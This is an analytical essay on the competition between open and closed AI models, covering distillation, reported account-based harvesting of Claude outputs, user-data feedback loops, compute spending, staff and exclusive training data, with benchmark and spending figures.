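Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models are matching closed ones faster than before. They divide recent history into periods that each begin when a closed model introduces a new kind of ability. An open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they take as the start of useful agents. These figures measure the time taken to match the first model of each period, but the leaders continue to improve after releasing it. The analysts also admit that they prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their own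 tests.

### How distillation passes on data

A follower can use distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, to benefit from data it has never seen. Suppose a laboratory pays lawyers to write thousands of worked legal problems and trains its model on them. A competitor can't read that collection, but it can give the first model new legal problems and train its own model on the answers, which contain some of what the first model learned from the lawyers.

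In formal terms, let T(y | x) be the probability that the stronger model, the teacher, gives answer y to prompt x, and S(y | x) the same probability for the student. When the student trains on answers sampled from the teacher, its average loss on a prompt is

H(T) + KL(T‖S)

The first term is the unpredictability of the teacher's own answers. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Training therefore pushes the student towards the teacher's behaviour, at least on the kinds of prompt it trains on. Training the student doesn't require the original text, the teacher's parameters or details of how the teacher's developer trained it.

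The table gives results from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) for DeepSeek-R1 and smaller Qwen models trained on its outputs. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (37 billion active parameters) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student with 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
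| Student with 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The students keep most of the teacher's skill on MATH but lose much more on GPQA, which also requires scientific knowledge. A small student can store fewer facts, and a few billion tokens of answers won't include most of what its teacher has learned.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. That month, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a US congressional committee.

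Epoch AI reports that MiniMax might have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, while around 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price of $40 per million output tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $4 million, which is extremely cheap compared with what laboratories pay experts for new tasks.

The public evidence that distillation is possible is much stronger than the evidence of how much it has helped Chinese developers. Anthropic based its accusations on its own account records, which outsiders can't examine, and it competes with the companies it accused. The number of exchanges also doesn't show what a developer did with them or how much its model improved.

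Spending figures provide a weak independent check on whether a company is copying others. A company that copies what works should need fewer experiments, and so spend a larger share of its research compute budget on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that share at 23% for MiniMax, 12% for Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) and 10% for OpenAI. MiniMax fits the prediction, but its share falls to about 12% without its video models. Zhipu's GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, which could be because Zhipu distilled Claude or because the web text it trained on contained many of Claude's answers.

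Epoch AI concludes that distillation might reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It can't fully replace reinforcement learning, in which a model must attempt tasks itself. A leader can also keep its best models private or offer them only to selected customers, as Google did at first with Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon. That protects the data behind a model but gives up sales.

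### The user-data loop

The case for a lasting data advantage is strongest for records of how people use AI products, because a company collects new ones every day. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the record includes the request, the agent's changes, the test results, and whether the programmer accepted, edited or rejected the work. The company can turn some of these records into training tasks to improve its agent. A better agent then attracts more users, who supply more records.

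Open-weight developers get less out of this loop. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text, but the models' developers don't automatically receive this text. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests closed laboratories may be able to pull ahead by training directly on user feedback.

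More records don't guarantee a growing lead, though. Suppose the loss caused by limited data falls in proportion to D^−0.28, as in the Chinchilla scaling law, where D is the number of records. If a follower's loss from limited data is 0.100, a leader with ten times as many records has a loss of 0.052. Once both have collected ten times more, their losses are 0.052 and 0.028. The leader still has ten times as much data, but its advantage has fallen from 0.048 to 0.025. To maintain its lead, it has to gain a larger share of users or keep finding new kinds of work that the follower hasn't seen.

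Coding agents are the best example so far. Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, and MBI Deep Dives quotes the argument that its many users gave it more real coding data than its competitors had. In October 2026 Anthropic still led FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of coding tasks, with 46% to OpenAI's 42%. Lee likewise scores Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 for software engineering and GPT-6 Astra at 164.

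Google had been weak at coding agents, but on 18 November Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' coding-agent index, compared with 58 for each of Anthropic's two best entries. If the loop had given Anthropic a decisive advantage, a competitor with fewer users shouldn't have caught up within eighteen months. Anthropic's early lead also has a simpler explanation. Cloutier and colleagues say the company concentrated on agents and the software around them while OpenAI was also working on other products, including web browsers.

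SpaceX tried to enter this loop by buying Cursor, a popular coding tool. The two companies announced a partnership to train models in April 2026 (Cursor, 2026). In July they released Grok 4.5, the first model trained with Cursor, according to Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. SpaceX completed the purchase in August for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. That day, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind. At the end of October, Grok was not among the six highest-scoring models on the Intelligence Index. The data had not given SpaceX a lead six months after the partnership was announced, though that is a short trial.

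The purchase may also put off the users who produce the data. Ehsan (2026) notes in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that many had picked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about whose model they used. If they leave, there will be less data to improve the model, and a weaker model will attract fewer users.

Privacy terms limit the loop further. Anthropic and OpenAI don't train on business customers' data by default, and individual users can opt out. Businesses probably supply many of the most valuable examples, because they have long projects and specialist work that never appear in public. Before SpaceX introduced its agent Grok Bot in August, Cursor employees investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. A company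 that breaks its promises about such data risks losing the customers who provide it.

### Data against compute and staff

Compute explains the gap between the leaders and most of their followers better than data does. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Much of a laboratory's compute goes into experiments to work out which methods and data to use. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on research compute at $5 billion in 2024, compared with $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Zhipu in roughly the following year.

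Revenue helps maintain this difference. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so they have less to spend on chips and data. Export controls also restrict which chips they can buy.

Compute explains much less about who leads among the richest companies. MBI Deep Dives thinks it would be silly to expect OpenAI or Anthropic to have more compute than Google or Meta over the next few years. Cursor says SpaceX has the largest fleet of AI chips in the world, yet SpaceX's models trail. Meta was third on the old version of the Intelligence Index in September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), but by November its best listed model was 17 points behind Google's on the new version. Meta has enormous amounts of data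 and compute, so something else must be holding it back.

Skilled staff may also help explain which companies lead. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But researchers change employers and take knowledge with them, so a better method rarely stays exclusive for long. A company's choice of what to work on and its ability to turn experiments into a finished model seem harder to copy. These are difficult to measure, however, and "talent" risks becoming a name for whatever data and compute don't explain.

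The effect of good data is also hard to separate from the effect of good staff, because researchers decide which pages to keep, which tasks to commission and how to grade them. Most public evidence that data matters is about this selection work, which a company can do well without owning a search engine or a social network.

### Why exclusive data may matter more in future

Past rankings date from a period when every laboratory could copy much the same web. DePue's prediction that models will diverge is about the next period, when laboratories rely more on private archives, commissioned tasks and data from their own users. MBI Deep Dives argues that without exclusive data, a developer's compute can only produce an efficient copy of what everybody else has.

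Some of the 2026 results fit the idea that better data decides who leads. No developer led on all nine tests in the new Intelligence Index. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI is stronger in mathematics and Anthropic in software engineering. Kimi K3.1 Pro was furthest behind on the scientific and academic tests. It scored 34% on a set of research tasks where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, and 37% on difficult expert questions where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. Laboratories pay experts to write new material in those subjects, and private tests make it harder for followers to prepare. But Kimi had the highest score on one of the coding tests, and larger models tend to know more facts even when they train on the same text.

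Exclusive data would give a lasting lead only if competitors couldn't find a substitute, reach the same skill through reinforcement learning, or learn it from the finished model's answers. Medical records or the results of failed experiments might meet the first two conditions, since nobody can work them out from public text. The third is harder to meet, because selling access to a model means selling its answers. Willison quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who suggests that the United States should prohibit terms of service that forbid distillation (training a model on another model's answers), at least against American companies. That would make the third condition even harder to meet.

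A temporary lead can still be worth a lot of money. Open-weight models lag by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic brings in about $23 billion in revenue over that time. If a collection raised that revenue by 5% before competitors caught up, it would add over $1 billion, less the cost of serving the extra customers. Laboratories may therefore have good reason to bid heavily for exclusive data, even if each collection puts them ahead for only a few months.
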